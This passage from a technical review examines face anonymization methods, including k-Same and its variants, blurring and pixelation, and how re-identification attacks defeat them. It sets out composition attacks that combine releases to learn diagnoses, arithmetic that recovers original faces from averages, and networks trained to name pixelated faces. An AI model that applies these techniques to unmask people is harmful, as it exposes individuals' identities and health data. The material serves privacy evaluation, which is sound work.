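Even when a real recognizer misses, its ranking is better than random. Suppose that, in a gallery of 1,000 people, a recognizer ranks the right person first for 10% of the photos, so its rank-1 accuracy is 10%. For each of the other photos, 10% of the strangers score higher than the right person, who ranks about 100th. If the gallery shrinks to the right person and two random strangers, the chance that neither stranger scores higher on one of those other photos is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Rank-1 accuracy rises to 10% + 90% × 81%, or about 83%.

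| People | Accuracy | Multiple of chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 9.9% |
| 3, if misses are pure guesses | 40% | 1.2 | 10% |
| 3, if misses are near misses | 83% | 2.5 | 74% |

The last row uses the same photos and recognizer as the first. The anonymized faces contained useful information about almost everyone, but rank-1 accuracy in a large gallery doesn't count near misses. Accuracy as a multiple of chance is misleading here, since it is highest for the attacker who identifies the fewest photos.

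Hanisch and colleagues found that for most methods, accuracy rose by more than chance could explain as groups got smaller, which suggests many near misses. Accuracy on k-Same-Pixel stayed closest to chance. Even so, it was 60% among three random people and 90% among three selected people, or 40% and 85% after correcting for chance. Accuracy across a range of group sizes is therefore much more informative than accuracy at any single size.

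### Different metrics for the same matches

Of the 49 papers on anonymizing faces, voices and other biometric data that Hanisch and colleagues reviewed, 36 measured privacy by accuracy or a similar metric, and 10 by the equal error rate. Papers on faces use a wider range of metrics. The methods in the survey by Wei and colleagues were evaluated by recognition rates, "success rates," areas under curves, embedding distances and, in some early cases, people's subjective impressions. In *How Private is Private?* (2026), Wei, Yu and colleagues counted more than 20 metrics and 60 datasets in over 100 papers.

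In an invented example, two methods each anonymize one photo of each of four people, and an attacker compares the results with a gallery of 100. The table gives the similarity between each anonymized photo and the same person's gallery photo, and that person's rank in the list of matches.

| Person | Method A: similarity | Method A: rank | Method B: similarity | Method B: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
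| Ana | 0.45 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Carla | 0.05 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
| David | 0.05 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 |

The safer method then depends on the metric:

| Metric (lower is safer) | Method A | Method B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.15 | 0.25 | A |
| Rank-1 accuracy | 25% | 0% | B |
| Top-5 accuracy | 25% | 100% | A |
| Share accepted at threshold 0.4 | 25% | 0% | B |
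| Share accepted at threshold 0.2 | 25% | 100% | A |

Top-1 (or rank-1) accuracy measures how often an attacker succeeds by trusting the first result, and top-5 accuracy measures how often one succeeds by checking the first five. The second attacker does noticeably better in practice. In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, a cloak called AdvCloak protected 65.7% of photos by the top-1 measure, averaged over six recognizers, but only 54.6% by the top-5 measure.

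Average similarity is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure any attacker's success. *iFADIT* (2025), which presents a reversible face generator, measures privacy by the similarity and distance between anonymized and original faces. In the example, the average doesn't show that Method A left Ana fully exposed.

A fixed threshold has a different weakness in that it can count an identifiable face as anonymous. *AnonFACES* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2020) blends k faces into one new face and counts a re-identification if the distance between the new face and any of the originals is below 0.6, the threshold for the Dlib recognizer. If that happens, the system reduces that person's weight in the blend and tries again, until no original is closer than 0.6. This guarantees a perfect score on Dlib's threshold. But a face at a distance of 0.61 passes even if the right person is still the closest match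 in the gallery, and another recognizer may measure the distance quite differently.

The choice of metric can also reverse the ranking of real methods. Wei and colleagues tested k-Same (with k = 10) and CIAGAN on LFW in their toolbox paper. With ArcFace, the true accept rate at a 0.1% false accept rate was 3.5% for k-Same and 7.3% for CIAGAN, so k-Same looked safer. They also reported a "protection success rate," the share of faces that fall below the recognition threshold. CIAGAN looked safer by that measure, at 59.8% compared with 54.5% for k-Same. The ranking also reversed with CosFace and AdaFace. A likely reason is that k-Same's averaged faces each resemble many people. An averaged face often clears an ordinary threshold when compared with its original, but also when compared with strangers' faces. Limiting false accepts to 0.1% therefore requires a higher threshold, which rejects most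 of the true matches. The protection success rate counts only same-person pairs, so false matches with strangers don't affect it.

The type of attack can also change which anonymization method scores better. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues found that verification failed on 58% of DP Snow faces and 42% of k-Same faces, which favors DP Snow. Identification failed on 79% of DP Snow faces and 94% of k-Same faces, which favors k-Same. Their verification test compared each anonymized face with the photo it came from, and a k-Same average includes that photo. In the identification test, the attacker had only other photos of the person and had to choose among hundreds of people.

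All of these scores are averages. If a recognizer identifies 5% of the photos of 100 people, with 20 photos each, it may have identified one photo of every person, or every photo of five people. The average is the same, but the second result is much worse for those five. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues broke their results down by race and sex and found that, under most anonymization methods, ArcFace recognized Black men most often. When they tried Face++, a commercial recognizer, on three face generators, the disadvantage fell mostly on White people. The breakdown by group therefore also depends on the recognizer.

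### Faces that the software never finds

A score also depends on how the evaluator counts the faces that the detector misses. In the tests by Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues, a good detector found a face in only 46% of pixelated photos. If it finds 46 faces in 100 photos and the recognizer identifies 23 of them, an evaluator who counts the undetected faces as protected will report an accuracy of 23%, while one who drops them will report 50%. An attacker who marks the faces by hand may identify more than 23. Hanisch and colleagues avoided this problem by cropping the photos before anonymizing them, so their attacker knew where each face was.

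Dropping the undetected faces can also leave very few to measure. For a black mask over the face, the toolbox paper gives true accept rates on LFW of 42.86%, 57.14% and 28.57% with its three recognizers. These equal 6/14, 8/14 and 4/14, which suggests that only about 14 of the 3,000 same-person pairs in the standard LFW test remained. On AgeDB, all three rates for the same mask were below 1%. Judging by the LFW results alone, a black mask would seem to protect people much less than k-Same does.

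Anonymization tools can miss faces. Fawkes failed to alter 28% of the photos in the FairDeFace study and 51% of those in DemogPairs, with more failures among Asian women and Black men. The published scores cover only the photos it altered, so they leave out users who got no protection because it couldn't process their photos.

### Shared test software

*SEBA* (2024) and *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026) both test many methods in a common way, but they simulate different attackers. In *SEBA*, Todt and colleagues combined the retraining and selection of Hanisch and colleagues with an optional restoration attack, which tries to undo the anonymization before running recognition. The software splits a photo collection into two sets with no people in common and trains the attacker on one. From the other, it selects people with the Distinctive strategy, enrolls some of their photos and tests the rest. It includes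 16 face anonymization methods and ten ways to reverse them.

SEBA also measures how useful the altered photos remain, for example by a face detector's confidence, which counts as zero when it finds no face. Because most methods can trade privacy for usefulness, Todt and colleagues run each one at several strengths, plot usefulness against privacy, and take the area under the curve as an overall score. They recommend computing this score with and without the restoration step and keeping the lower value.

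In a trial with 100 CelebA people, the strongest blur and the largest eye bar reduced the recognizer's accuracy to below 40%, and in some cases below 30%, where chance was 1%. Blur had a better overall score than the eye bar without the restoration step, which tries to undo the anonymization, but a worse score with it. Restoration made the recognizer less accurate in this trial. The overall score is convenient for a quick comparison, but a method can improve it by producing realistic pictures as well as by protecting privacy, so the accuracies behind it still matter.

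FDeID-Toolbox runs 17 methods on the same photos and checks privacy, image quality and the survival of six kinds of information, including age, expression and pulse. This shared setup removes many accidental differences between papers. For privacy, however, it uses pretrained versions of ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace to compare faces and doesn't retrain them on anonymized photos. Wei and colleagues conclude that two variants of k-Same give the strongest protection of the 17, but their ranking applies to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the anonymization.

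### Whether recent papers test adaptive attackers

Adaptive tests were rare in the 49 papers Hanisch and colleagues reviewed. Only eight papers trained a recognizer on anonymized data, and 12 used more than one recognizer. Only one considered whether an attacker could reverse the anonymization, and it did so only in theory.

Testing with several recognizers has since become more common. Labarbarie and colleagues used three. *NullFace* (2025), which presents another face generator, uses two that played no part in creating the new faces, so a method can't score well merely because it was tuned to fool the recognizer that tests it. *How Private is Private?* averages embedding differences over three pretrained recognizers. Using several recognizers gives a better test than using one, but it doesn't adapt any of them to the anonymization.

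In a few papers, the attacker trains on anonymized faces. *FaceAnonyMixer* (2025) includes an attacker who collects pairs of original and anonymized faces and trains a network to turn one into the other. In *FairDeFace*, the attacker anonymizes photos of the suspects, computes their embeddings with ArcFace and trains a classifier on them. This attack failed on more than 90% of the photos for five of the seven methods, but only the classifier was trained on anonymized faces. ArcFace had been trained on clear ones. Hanisch and colleagues' standard recognizers, also trained on clear faces, missed more than 70% of the blurred faces, while a retrained network identified most of them.

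## k-Same: averaging faces to cap recognition at 1/k

A measured re-identification score applies only to the recognizer, people and metric used. Newton and colleagues designed k-Same to give a limit on recognition that holds for every recognizer, including future ones. They adapted k-anonymity, which Latanya Sweeney had developed for tables of personal data such as hospital records. A table is k-anonymous if each released record fits at least k people equally well. For faces, every picture in the released set must appear at least k times, each time for a different person.

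If a publisher blacks out every face, or replaces every face with the average of the whole collection, an attacker can only guess who is who. The average keeps more of the original face. In an example with two people, Newton and colleagues measured a pixel distance of 14,187 between one person's face and a black rectangle, and 2,143 between the same face and the average. k-Same keeps still more by averaging small groups of similar faces.

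### The algorithm

The basic version, k-Same-Pixel, starts from a collection of aligned photos, one per person:

1. Pick any face in the collection.
2. Find the k faces closest to it, counting the face itself.
3. Average those k faces pixel by pixel.
4. Add k copies of the average to the release.
5. Remove the k originals from the collection and return to step 1.
6. Once fewer than 2k faces remain, average all of them as the last group, which can therefore have up to 2k − 1 members.

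The other version, k-Same-Eigen, differs only in step 3, where it averages the faces' Eigenfaces descriptions instead of their pixels and turns the result back into a picture. These descriptions keep only the most important patterns of light and dark, so the pictures look blurrier.

In a toy example with k = 2, six people each have a face of two gray values, one for the eyes and one for the mouth. The table shows what k-Same-Pixel releases for each person if it starts with Ana, and what it releases if it starts with Ben and then picks Ana.

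| Person | Original face | Release 1 (starts with Ana) | Release 2 (starts with Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (50, 60) | (56, 68) | (75, 60) |
| Ben | (62, 76) | (56, 68) | (65, 80) |
| Carla | (68, 84) | (84, 72) | (65, 80) |
| David | (100, 60) | (84, 72) | (75, 60) |
| Eva | (130, 100) | (133, 104) | (133, 104) |
| Felix | (136, 108) | (133, 104) | (133, 104) |

In Release 1, the face closest to Ana's is Ben's, at a distance of 20, so k-Same pairs them. It then pairs Carla with David, which leaves Eva and Felix as the last pair. In Release 2, Ben's closest neighbor is Carla, at a distance of 10. That leaves Ana with David, who is 50 away, so their average doesn't closely resemble either of them.

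The order therefore affects how much detail survives. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for large collections, so Newton and colleagues don't try. People with few lookalikes, such as David, tend to lose the most detail. Wei and colleagues list bias in unevenly distributed collections as a drawback of the whole family of methods.

### Why no recognizer can beat 1/k

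The theorem states that if the collection has one photo per person, no face recognition software can link a released picture to the right person with a probability above 1/k. Newton and colleagues prove it by considering three cases:

- The recognizer's k best matches are exactly the k people in the group. The k copies are indistinguishable, so assigning a copy to the right one of those people has a probability of 1/k.
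- Some of the k best matches come from outside the group. The probability is zero if the right person is not among them, and 1/k otherwise.
- The attacker already knows which k people are in the group. Naming the same one of them for every copy is right exactly once in k times.

All three cases rest on the fact that a recognizer has to treat identical pictures identically. Suppose that, when shown a group's average, it names the first member with probability *p*₁, the second with probability *p*₂, and so on. These probabilities are the same for every copy. The first member's copy gets the right name with probability *p*₁, the second member's with probability *p*₂, and the expected number of correct answers among the k copies is

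*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ≤ 1

The sum can't exceed 1 because the recognizer gives only one name per picture. On average, it therefore identifies at most one of the k copies correctly, a rate of 1/k. This holds regardless of how the recognizer works or what data it was trained on, so a parrot attack can't exceed the limit either.

The limit applies to the group as a whole. A recognizer that labels both copies of (56, 68) "Ana" always identifies Ana's copy and never Ben's. Ana is protected because the attacker can't tell which of the two labels is correct.

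Accuracy can also fall below 1/k. In Release 1, each average is closest to the two faces it was made from, so a nearest-match recognizer identifies one copy in each pair correctly, for 50% accuracy. In Release 2, the average of Ana and David is 25 away from each of them but only 20.6 from Ben. The recognizer therefore wrongly matches both copies to Ben, and its accuracy falls to 33%.

### The test on 805 faces

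Newton and colleagues tested both versions on 805 faces from the FERET database, with k set to 2, 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100. Average rank-1 accuracy with Eigenfaces was below 1/k for every k in the naive, reverse and parrot tests. In the naive test at k = 2, both versions scored 1.6% below the 50% limit in relative terms. At k = 100, k-Same-Pixel scored 63% below the 1% limit and k-Same-Eigen 81% below it, which is about three correct matches out of 805 for k-Same-Pixel and one or two for k-Same-Eigen.

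The recognizer gives every copy of a group's average face the same name, so it can correctly identify at most one person per group. With 805 faces, there are 402 groups at k = 2 and 8 at k = 100. The recognizer correctly identified someone in nearly every pair, but in fewer than half of the larger groups.

Meng and Sun explain in *Face De-identification with Perfect Privacy Protection* that accuracy comes so close to the limit because the face closest to a group's average normally belongs to that group. Exceptions occur when groups overlap, as with Ana, David and Ben in Release 2, and large groups probably overlap more often.

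The theorem already rules out a recognition rate above 1/k, so the experiment mainly shows how close an ordinary recognizer gets to that limit. At small k, it almost reaches it. A publisher who chooses k = 2 should expect an attacker with the original photos to match about half of the faces correctly.

The proof also depends on conditions that publishers often can't meet. Each person must have only one photo, and the publisher must have the complete collection at the start and release it only once. The attacker must have no information besides the faces that could help tell the k copies apart.

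### Several photos of one person

Two photos of the same person are often each other's closest match. If Ana had a second photo at (52, 62), k-Same would average her two photos and release two copies of (51, 61). Both copies show Ana, so a recognizer that names her is right both times.

Gross and Sweeney tested the 1/k limit in *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification*, using 203 people from Multi-PIE, a Carnegie Mellon collection of photos taken under controlled conditions. Each person appeared with neutral, surprised and squinting expressions. Rank-1 accuracy on these photos was far above 1/k. When the photos differed in lighting instead of expression, accuracy exceeded 1/k only at the lower values of k. The researchers got similar results when they accounted for which photos showed the same person.

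The theorem's 1/k limit can still fail when each group must contain k different people. Ana's three photos can end up in three groups whose other members are different, and if an attacker can tell that the three resulting pictures come from the same person, she is the only one who fits them all.

Gross and Sweeney proposed a replacement called (ε, k)-map. It adjusts a face until k reference people are almost equally likely to be its subject under a statistical model, with ε limiting the remaining difference. In the simplest version, the adjusted face is equally far from the reference photos of all k people. They tested it on 249 people with five photos each, taken in different lighting. They used one photo of each person as the probe and put the other four in the gallery. Rank-1 accuracy stayed below 1/k.

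This protection is weaker than what the original theorem guarantees. No recognizer can tell k identical copies apart, but a face that is equally far from k people by one measure may be much closer to one of them by another. The test used a simple nearest-match recognizer, so it doesn't show how well a different one would do.

### Two releases that overlap

Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, describe an attack on people who appear in more than one k-anonymous release. In their invented example, two hospitals publish anonymized patient records, one with k = 4 and the other with k = 6. Alice's employer knows her age, her zip code and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in the first table could be hers, and six in the second. Only one diagnosis, AIDS, appears in both sets, so it must be hers.

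The same attack works on averaged faces. Suppose the six people in the toy example are patients at two hospitals. One publishes Release 1 and the other Release 2, each with a diagnosis next to every picture. The attacker has Ben's photo and knows he is a patient at both. The attacker then finds the average face closest to Ben's in each release.

| Release | Closest average | Diagnoses next to its two copies | People in the group |
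|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (56, 68) | asthma, epilepsy | Ana, Ben |
| 2 | (65, 80) | epilepsy, diabetes | Ben, Carla |

Ben must have epilepsy, because it is the only diagnosis that appears in both rows. The attacker also learns which copy in each release is Ben's. Each release satisfies k-anonymity with k = 2, but the attacker can identify Ben by combining the two. Eva and Felix are still protected, because they are paired with each other in both releases.

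The attacker first has to find the right group, and the one with the closest average isn't always right. Ganta and colleagues tried choosing the closest average on census data grouped by microaggregation, the statistical technique k-Same's grouping is based on, and found the right group for about 70% of individuals. They also point out that the designers of k-anonymity methods did not intend them for independent releases. But a hospital has no practical way of knowing what every other hospital will publish about the same patients.

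Adding and subtracting pixel averages can also reveal an original photo. Suppose a third release pairs Ana with Carla, giving (59, 72). Adding this to the Ana–Ben average and subtracting the Ben–Carla average gives (56, 68) + (59, 72) − (65, 80) = (50, 60), which is Ana's original photo.

### What else the attacker knows

An attacker who has some of the original photos can do the same with a single release. If the attacker has Ana's photo and knows that hers is one of the two faces averaged into (56, 68), doubling the average and subtracting her face gives (62, 76), which is Ben's. For a group of k faces, the attacker needs k − 1 of the originals. The theorem still holds, because nobody can tell which of the two copies was Ben's. But the attacker has recovered his face and learned that he was in the collection, which could itself be sensitive information if the collection comes from an addiction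 clinic.

Newton and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker may be able to name all k people behind a picture and act against them as a group, and they advised publishers to consider this when choosing k. If all k people have the same diagnosis, the attacker can learn each person's diagnosis without telling them apart.

The theorem also covers only the face. In a video, clothes, behavior or companions can reveal which copy belongs to whom. If the attacker knows that Ben was abroad on the day of the recording, a picture that could show only Ana or Ben must show Ana.

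### Averaging with a separate set of faces

k-Same needs every face before it can form the first group. As Gross and Sweeney and *IdentityDP* (2021) both note, this makes it unsuitable for single images or video streams. The conditions of the theorem also get in the way of testing. A parrot attack on different photos needs several photos per person, and the evaluator has to divide the anonymized photos into a training set and a test set. Todt and colleagues found no straightforward way to make that division without breaking the guarantee.

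They therefore changed the method to average each photo with the k − 1 closest faces from a background set of 200 people who appear nowhere else in the experiment. This version can process one photo at a time, and any number of photos per person. The FDeID-Toolbox by Wei and colleagues also builds each new face from similar faces in a reference collection, using ten by default.

These versions no longer have the property that made the proof work. The background people are not in the release, so a released picture doesn't have to fit k of the people who are. If *x* is the original photo and *b*₁ to *b*ₖ₋₁ are the background faces, Todt and colleagues' version releases

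*y* = (*x* + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ₋₁) / k

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same background neighbors. Their released pictures then differ by (*x*_Ana − *x*_Ben)/k, because the background faces cancel out. With k = 10, a pixel that differed by 40 gray levels in the originals still differs by 4, which a person would hardly notice but software can measure. If everyone had the same background neighbors, all distances between faces would shrink by the same factor, so the order of the matches would stay the same. A parrot attack that compared pixels would then work about as well as on the original photos, apart from rounding errors.

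In practice, different people have different background neighbors, which can give the attacker another clue. This is true even if the average leaves out the original photo, because the original still determines which reference faces are averaged. A set of 200 people contains about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible groups of ten, so two people whose faces are released need not share the same group.

Measured recognition accuracy can still be low, as it was for the toolbox's k-Same against an unadapted ArcFace. But this is the same kind of evidence as a low score for any other filter, and the original algorithm's limit of 1/k doesn't apply. Researchers who report results for "k-Same" should therefore say which version they tested.

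### Keeping the expression and removing the ghosts

Several later methods keep the original guarantee and try to make the pictures more useful. Averaging faces with plain k-Same can change their expressions. In an example from *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification*, by Gross, Airoldi and colleagues, a neutral face seems to smile at k = 5. Their method, k-Same-Select, first divides the collection by a trait such as sex or expression and then runs k-Same separately on each part. Every picture still has at least k copies, so the theorem applies.

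They tested k-Same and k-Same-Select on 833 people from FERET, using Eigenfaces-style matching and a commercial recognizer called FaceIt. Rank-1 accuracy stayed below 1/k for both methods and both recognizers, and was about 50% at k = 2. As k rose, classifiers for sex and expression became less accurate under k-Same but slightly more accurate under k-Same-Select, probably because averaging faces with the same expression removes individual differences that would confuse the classifier.

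However, the publisher has to decide in advance which traits matter and label or estimate them for every photo. Each category also needs at least k people. Dividing a small collection by both sex and expression may leave some groups too small, or force the algorithm to average faces that have little else in common.

The other visible problem is ghosting. Aligning the eyes and nose doesn't align everything else, so an average can show two jawlines or a doubled mouth. *Model-Based Face De-Identification* (Gross, Sweeney and colleagues, 2006) avoids this with k-Same-M, which uses an active appearance model. The model describes a face by two sets of numbers, one for the positions of a mesh of points and one for the shading inside the mesh. k-Same-M averages these numbers over k people and draws a new face from the result, so mouths in different positions produce one mouth in an intermediate position.

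This test used 249 people from Multi-PIE, with neutral photos in the gallery and smiling ones as probes. This made it closer to a real search than the original algorithm's FERET test, which used the same photo as both gallery image and probe. Rank-1 accuracy was again below 1/k. It was slightly lower for k-Same than for k-Same-M, possibly because ghosting disturbs the recognizer. An expression classifier did slightly better on k-Same-M faces than on k-Same faces. The main extra work in k-Same-M is training its model, which requires faces with hand-marked meshes. For this experiment, the researchers marked the meshes by hand on all 498 photos.

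### Replacing the average with a generated face

The theorem requires the k copies to be identical, but it doesn't matter what they show. *k-Same-Net* (Meden, Emeršič and colleagues, 2018) uses this freedom to replace the average with a face generated by a neural network. The method divides the people to be protected into groups of k, does the same with a separate set of people whose photos trained the network, and assigns each protected group one training group. The network then blends the k training identities, but none of the original faces, into a new face that replaces all k faces in the protected group.

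The network was trained on 456 photos of 57 adults. Because the method needs at least as many training identities as people to protect, each test covered only 50 people, from a collection of posed photos called XM2VTS. Six recognizers identified between 79% and 93% of the original photos at rank 1. At k = 2, they identified between 1.6% and 2.1% of the anonymized photos, while random guessing would identify 2%. Larger values of k made no noticeable difference.

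Meden and colleagues also ran two of the recognizers on the older methods. k-Same-Pixel gave the least protection and k-Same-M did much better, though both stayed below 1/k. The order was reversed in the k-Same-M study, where plain k-Same had a slightly lower recognition rate. The two studies used different recognizers, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

The result for k-Same-Net is much better than the theorem's limit of 50% at k = 2. But it comes from a naive test, and only the 50% limit holds against every attacker. An attacker who learned which generated face stood for which pair would be right half the time. Heavy blurring and pixelation also scored well on the same test, so it was not very demanding.

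k-Same-Net can also copy each person's expression onto the generated face. To test this, the researchers anonymized expressive photos from another collection and ran an expression classifier on the results. It agreed with the labels for 81.2% of the faces at k = 2 and 92.4% at k = 5. However, faces with different expressions are no longer identical copies. If Ana was smiling in her original photo and Ben was frowning, anyone who has those photos can tell which generated face is whose. Meden and colleagues state that the 1/k limit survives only if expressions can't be used to infer identity. An attacker with the original photos violates that assumption.

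### "Perfect" protection

Meng and Sun object to averaging similar faces because choosing the closest neighbors preserves as much of the identity as possible. Their alternative, k-Same-furthest, builds two groups at once, one around a chosen face and the other around the face furthest from it. It then replaces every face in each group with the average of the other group. Newton and colleagues had left a similar goal, a guaranteed recognition rate of zero, as an open problem.

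Meng and Sun prove that a recognizer can never match a swapped face to its original if it measures distance the same way the algorithm does. They tested this on faces of 40 people, using an active appearance model to measure distance. A recognizer based on the same model had a rank-1 accuracy of zero at every k. Eigenfaces, which measures distance differently, had an accuracy slightly above zero. On faces anonymized with k-Same-M, the first recognizer's accuracy was only about two to three percentage points below 1/k.

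The proof also assumes that the attacker looks for the closest face. With only Ana, Ben, Eva and Felix from the toy example and k = 2, the swap gives Ana and Ben the face (133, 104), and Eva and Felix the face (56, 68). A naive recognizer then identifies Ana's picture as Eva or Felix, and misidentifies the other three people too.

An attacker who knows the method can look for the furthest face instead. The furthest from (133, 104) is Ana's, at a distance of 94, and the furthest from (56, 68) is Felix's, at 89. If the attacker names Ana for the first two pictures and Felix for the other two, two of the four answers are correct, or 50%. The swap still produces k identical copies of each picture, so this attacker can't beat 1/k, but the "perfect" protection is now only as strong as ordinary k-Same's.

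## Blurring and pixelation

k-Same needs a whole collection of faces before it can alter one. Blurring and pixelation need only the photo in hand, but they offer no limit like 1/k. Their users have mostly trusted them because viewers can't recognize the altered faces, and two studies tested that trust with software. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, trained neural networks that named most of the people behind pixelated faces. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta, reconstructed blurred pictures and recommended coarse pixelation as a safer replacement. These results seem to conflict, but the arithmetic of the two operations explains most of the difference.

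### What blur removes

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, an operation called convolution. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the gray value in column *x* and row *y*, the blurred value is

*g*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*i*, *j*) *f*(*x* + *i*, *y* + *j*)

The weights *k*(*i*, *j*) add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−(*i*² + *j*²)/2σ²), so nearby pixels count most. A larger standard deviation σ, measured in pixels, gives a stronger blur.

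Any picture is a sum of light and dark waves, from broad ones that shade the cheeks to narrow ones that draw the eyelashes. Gaussian blur keeps the spacing of each wave and reduces its contrast. If a wave repeats every *p* pixels, the blur multiplies its contrast by

exp(−2π²σ²/*p*²)

The table applies this to waves that originally swing 50 gray levels above and below a medium gray of 128, with σ = 5.

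| Wave repeats every | Factor | Swing after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.62 | 31 gray levels |
| 16 pixels | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| 10 pixels | 0.0072 | 0.36 |
| 8 pixels | 0.00045 | 0.022 |
| 6 pixels | 0.0000011 | 0.00006 |

Because no factor is exactly zero, an attacker who had the blurred values with unlimited precision could recover the original by dividing each wave by its factor. But an ordinary image file stores only whole gray levels from 0 to 255. On a flat background, the 10-pixel wave would run from 127.64 to 128.36, so every pixel would round to 128 and the wave could not be recovered.

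The background in a real photo varies, so some pixels are already close to a rounding boundary, and a faint wave can change how they round. If the rounding errors behave like random noise, their standard deviation is about 0.29 gray levels, and measuring one wave across all *N* pixels of a face leaves an uncertainty of about 0.29 × √(2/*N*). For a 128 by 128 pixel face, that is 0.003 gray levels. The 10-pixel and 8-pixel waves are above this limit, so an attacker could in principle recover them. The 6-pixel wave is far below it, so software could only guess at it from what faces usually look like.

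Simply dividing by the factors works badly even for waves above the limit. Restoring the 10-pixel wave means multiplying it by 139, which also turns a rounding error of half a gray level at that wavelength into an error of about 70 gray levels. A successful attack has to account for the rounding.

*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) argues that deblurring can't recover a face after a strong Gaussian blur, because the blur effectively removes all the fine detail. The table supports this for the finest detail, but recognizers can match faces without it. In the toolbox tests by Wei and colleagues, an unadapted ArcFace still accepted 93.5% of same-person pairs from LFW after a blur with σ = 20, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. AdaFace accepted 85% on LFW but only 31% on AgeDB, so a publisher can't use σ alone to judge how well a blur protects a face.

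### What pixelation removes

Pixelation divides the face into square blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average. For a block *B* of *n* by *n* pixels, each new value is

*g*(*B*) = (1/*n*²) Σ *f*(*x*, *y*), summed over all pixels (*x*, *y*) in *B*

Pixelation replaces the 256 values in a 16-by-16-pixel block with their average. Unlike blur, it discards information even when the values are stored with unlimited precision. For example, a row of pixels with the values 10, 30, 50 and 70, the same row reversed, and a row of four 40s all average 40, so an attacker can't tell from the pixelated picture which was the original.

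The block averages left by pixelation can still be enough to identify someone. Dividing a 92-by-112-pixel face image into 16-pixel blocks leaves a 6-by-7 grid, or 42 values. At 8 bits each, these values take up 336 bits, while identifying one of 40 people takes only log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, and identifying one of 530 takes 9.05 bits. This count doesn't prove that identification will succeed, because most of the 336 bits reflect lighting, pose and expression, and neighboring blocks tend to be similar.

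The number of blocks across the face matters more than their size in pixels. A 16-pixel block leaves 14 blocks across a face 224 pixels wide, but only two across a face 32 pixels wide. Papers also use notation such as "16 × 16" differently, for either the size of each block or the number of blocks. In McPherson and colleagues' paper, "16 × 16" means blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so a larger number means stronger pixelation. *Privacy Blur* uses "4 × 4" for a grid of four by four blocks, so a larger number there means weaker pixelation.

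Research on small, distant faces gives a rough idea of how many blocks a pixelated face can have before it becomes recognizable. An attacker can shrink a pixelated face to a tiny photo with one pixel per block. Images in TinyFace, a standard collection of tiny face photos, average 20 by 16 pixels, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). Narayan and Patel (2026), in *FaceMoE*, reached a rank-1 accuracy of 76.2% on TinyFace, and *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) reports 76.0%. One of the networks that Narayan and Patel compared reached 75.8% without any training on TinyFace.

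People do much worse at about this size. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers whether deliberately difficult pairs of photos showed the same man. When one photo had only 10 pixels between the pupils (a face a little over 20 pixels wide), the volunteers were right 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing, but their average confidence was still 77%. A publisher who checks a pixelated face by eye can therefore badly underestimate what software can do.

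Low resolution also doesn't protect everyone equally against a recognizer that hasn't been adapted to it. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, pixelated computer-generated faces and searched for them with ArcFace in a gallery of 167. ArcFace missed more true matches as the resolution fell, and the increase was larger for the faces of women and of Black and Asian people, so the faces of White men stayed easier to identify at the same setting.

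### Naming people from a known list

McPherson and colleagues simulated an attacker who has a list of everyone who might be in the altered photos and clear photos of each person. Their example is a company that stores altered photos from a social network and wants to know which users they show. The attacker knows the block size used for pixelation. For YouTube's face-blurring tool, whose workings aren't public, the attacker can only upload videos and look at the results.

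This is a parrot attack, and it used different photos for training and testing. The researchers altered all the photos and trained a new network for each type of alteration. Each network took an altered face as input and chose a name from the list. The networks were small and simple, and the researchers expected more sophisticated ones to do better.

They used two collections of faces:

- The AT&T collection has ten photos each of 40 people, at 92 by 112 pixels. Eight photos of each person went into training and two into testing.
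- FaceScrub has web photos of 530 celebrities. Because some weren't in color, the researchers converted them all to grayscale, and then scaled them to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained on 60,733 photos, about 115 per person, and tested on ten per person.

These were the rank-1 accuracies:

| Alteration | AT&T, 40 people | FaceScrub, 530 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 75.5% |
| Pixelation, 2-pixel blocks | 95.0% | 71.5% |
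| Pixelation, 4-pixel blocks | 96.3% | 69.9% |
| Pixelation, 8-pixel blocks | 95.0% | 65.3% |
| Pixelation, 16-pixel blocks | 96.3% | 57.6% |
| YouTube blur | 57.8% | not tested |
| Random guessing | 2.5% | 0.19% |

Pixelation had no measurable effect on recognition of the AT&T faces. The test set had only 80 photos, so the difference between 95.0% and 96.3% accuracy is a single photo. On FaceScrub, the coarsest pixelation lowered the attacker's accuracy by 18 percentage points, but it was still about 300 times chance. The right name was among the network's top five guesses 72% of the time.

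To test YouTube's tool, the researchers made videos that showed each AT&T photo for one second, had YouTube blur the faces, and used five frames per photo. They couldn't recognize any of the blurred faces themselves. The network's accuracy of 57.8% is a rough figure because it comes from 400 frames that show only 80 different photos. It is also weak evidence about YouTube's tool today, which may have changed since 2016.

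Newton and colleagues had already found that pixelation failed even a naive test, in which each pixelated photo was compared with a set of photos that included its original. McPherson and colleagues' result is more relevant to a real attack because they tested their network on photos it wasn't trained on. The network still needed many labeled photos of every suspect, and it always picked one of the suspects, even if the person in the picture wasn't among them.

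### Searching for the original picture

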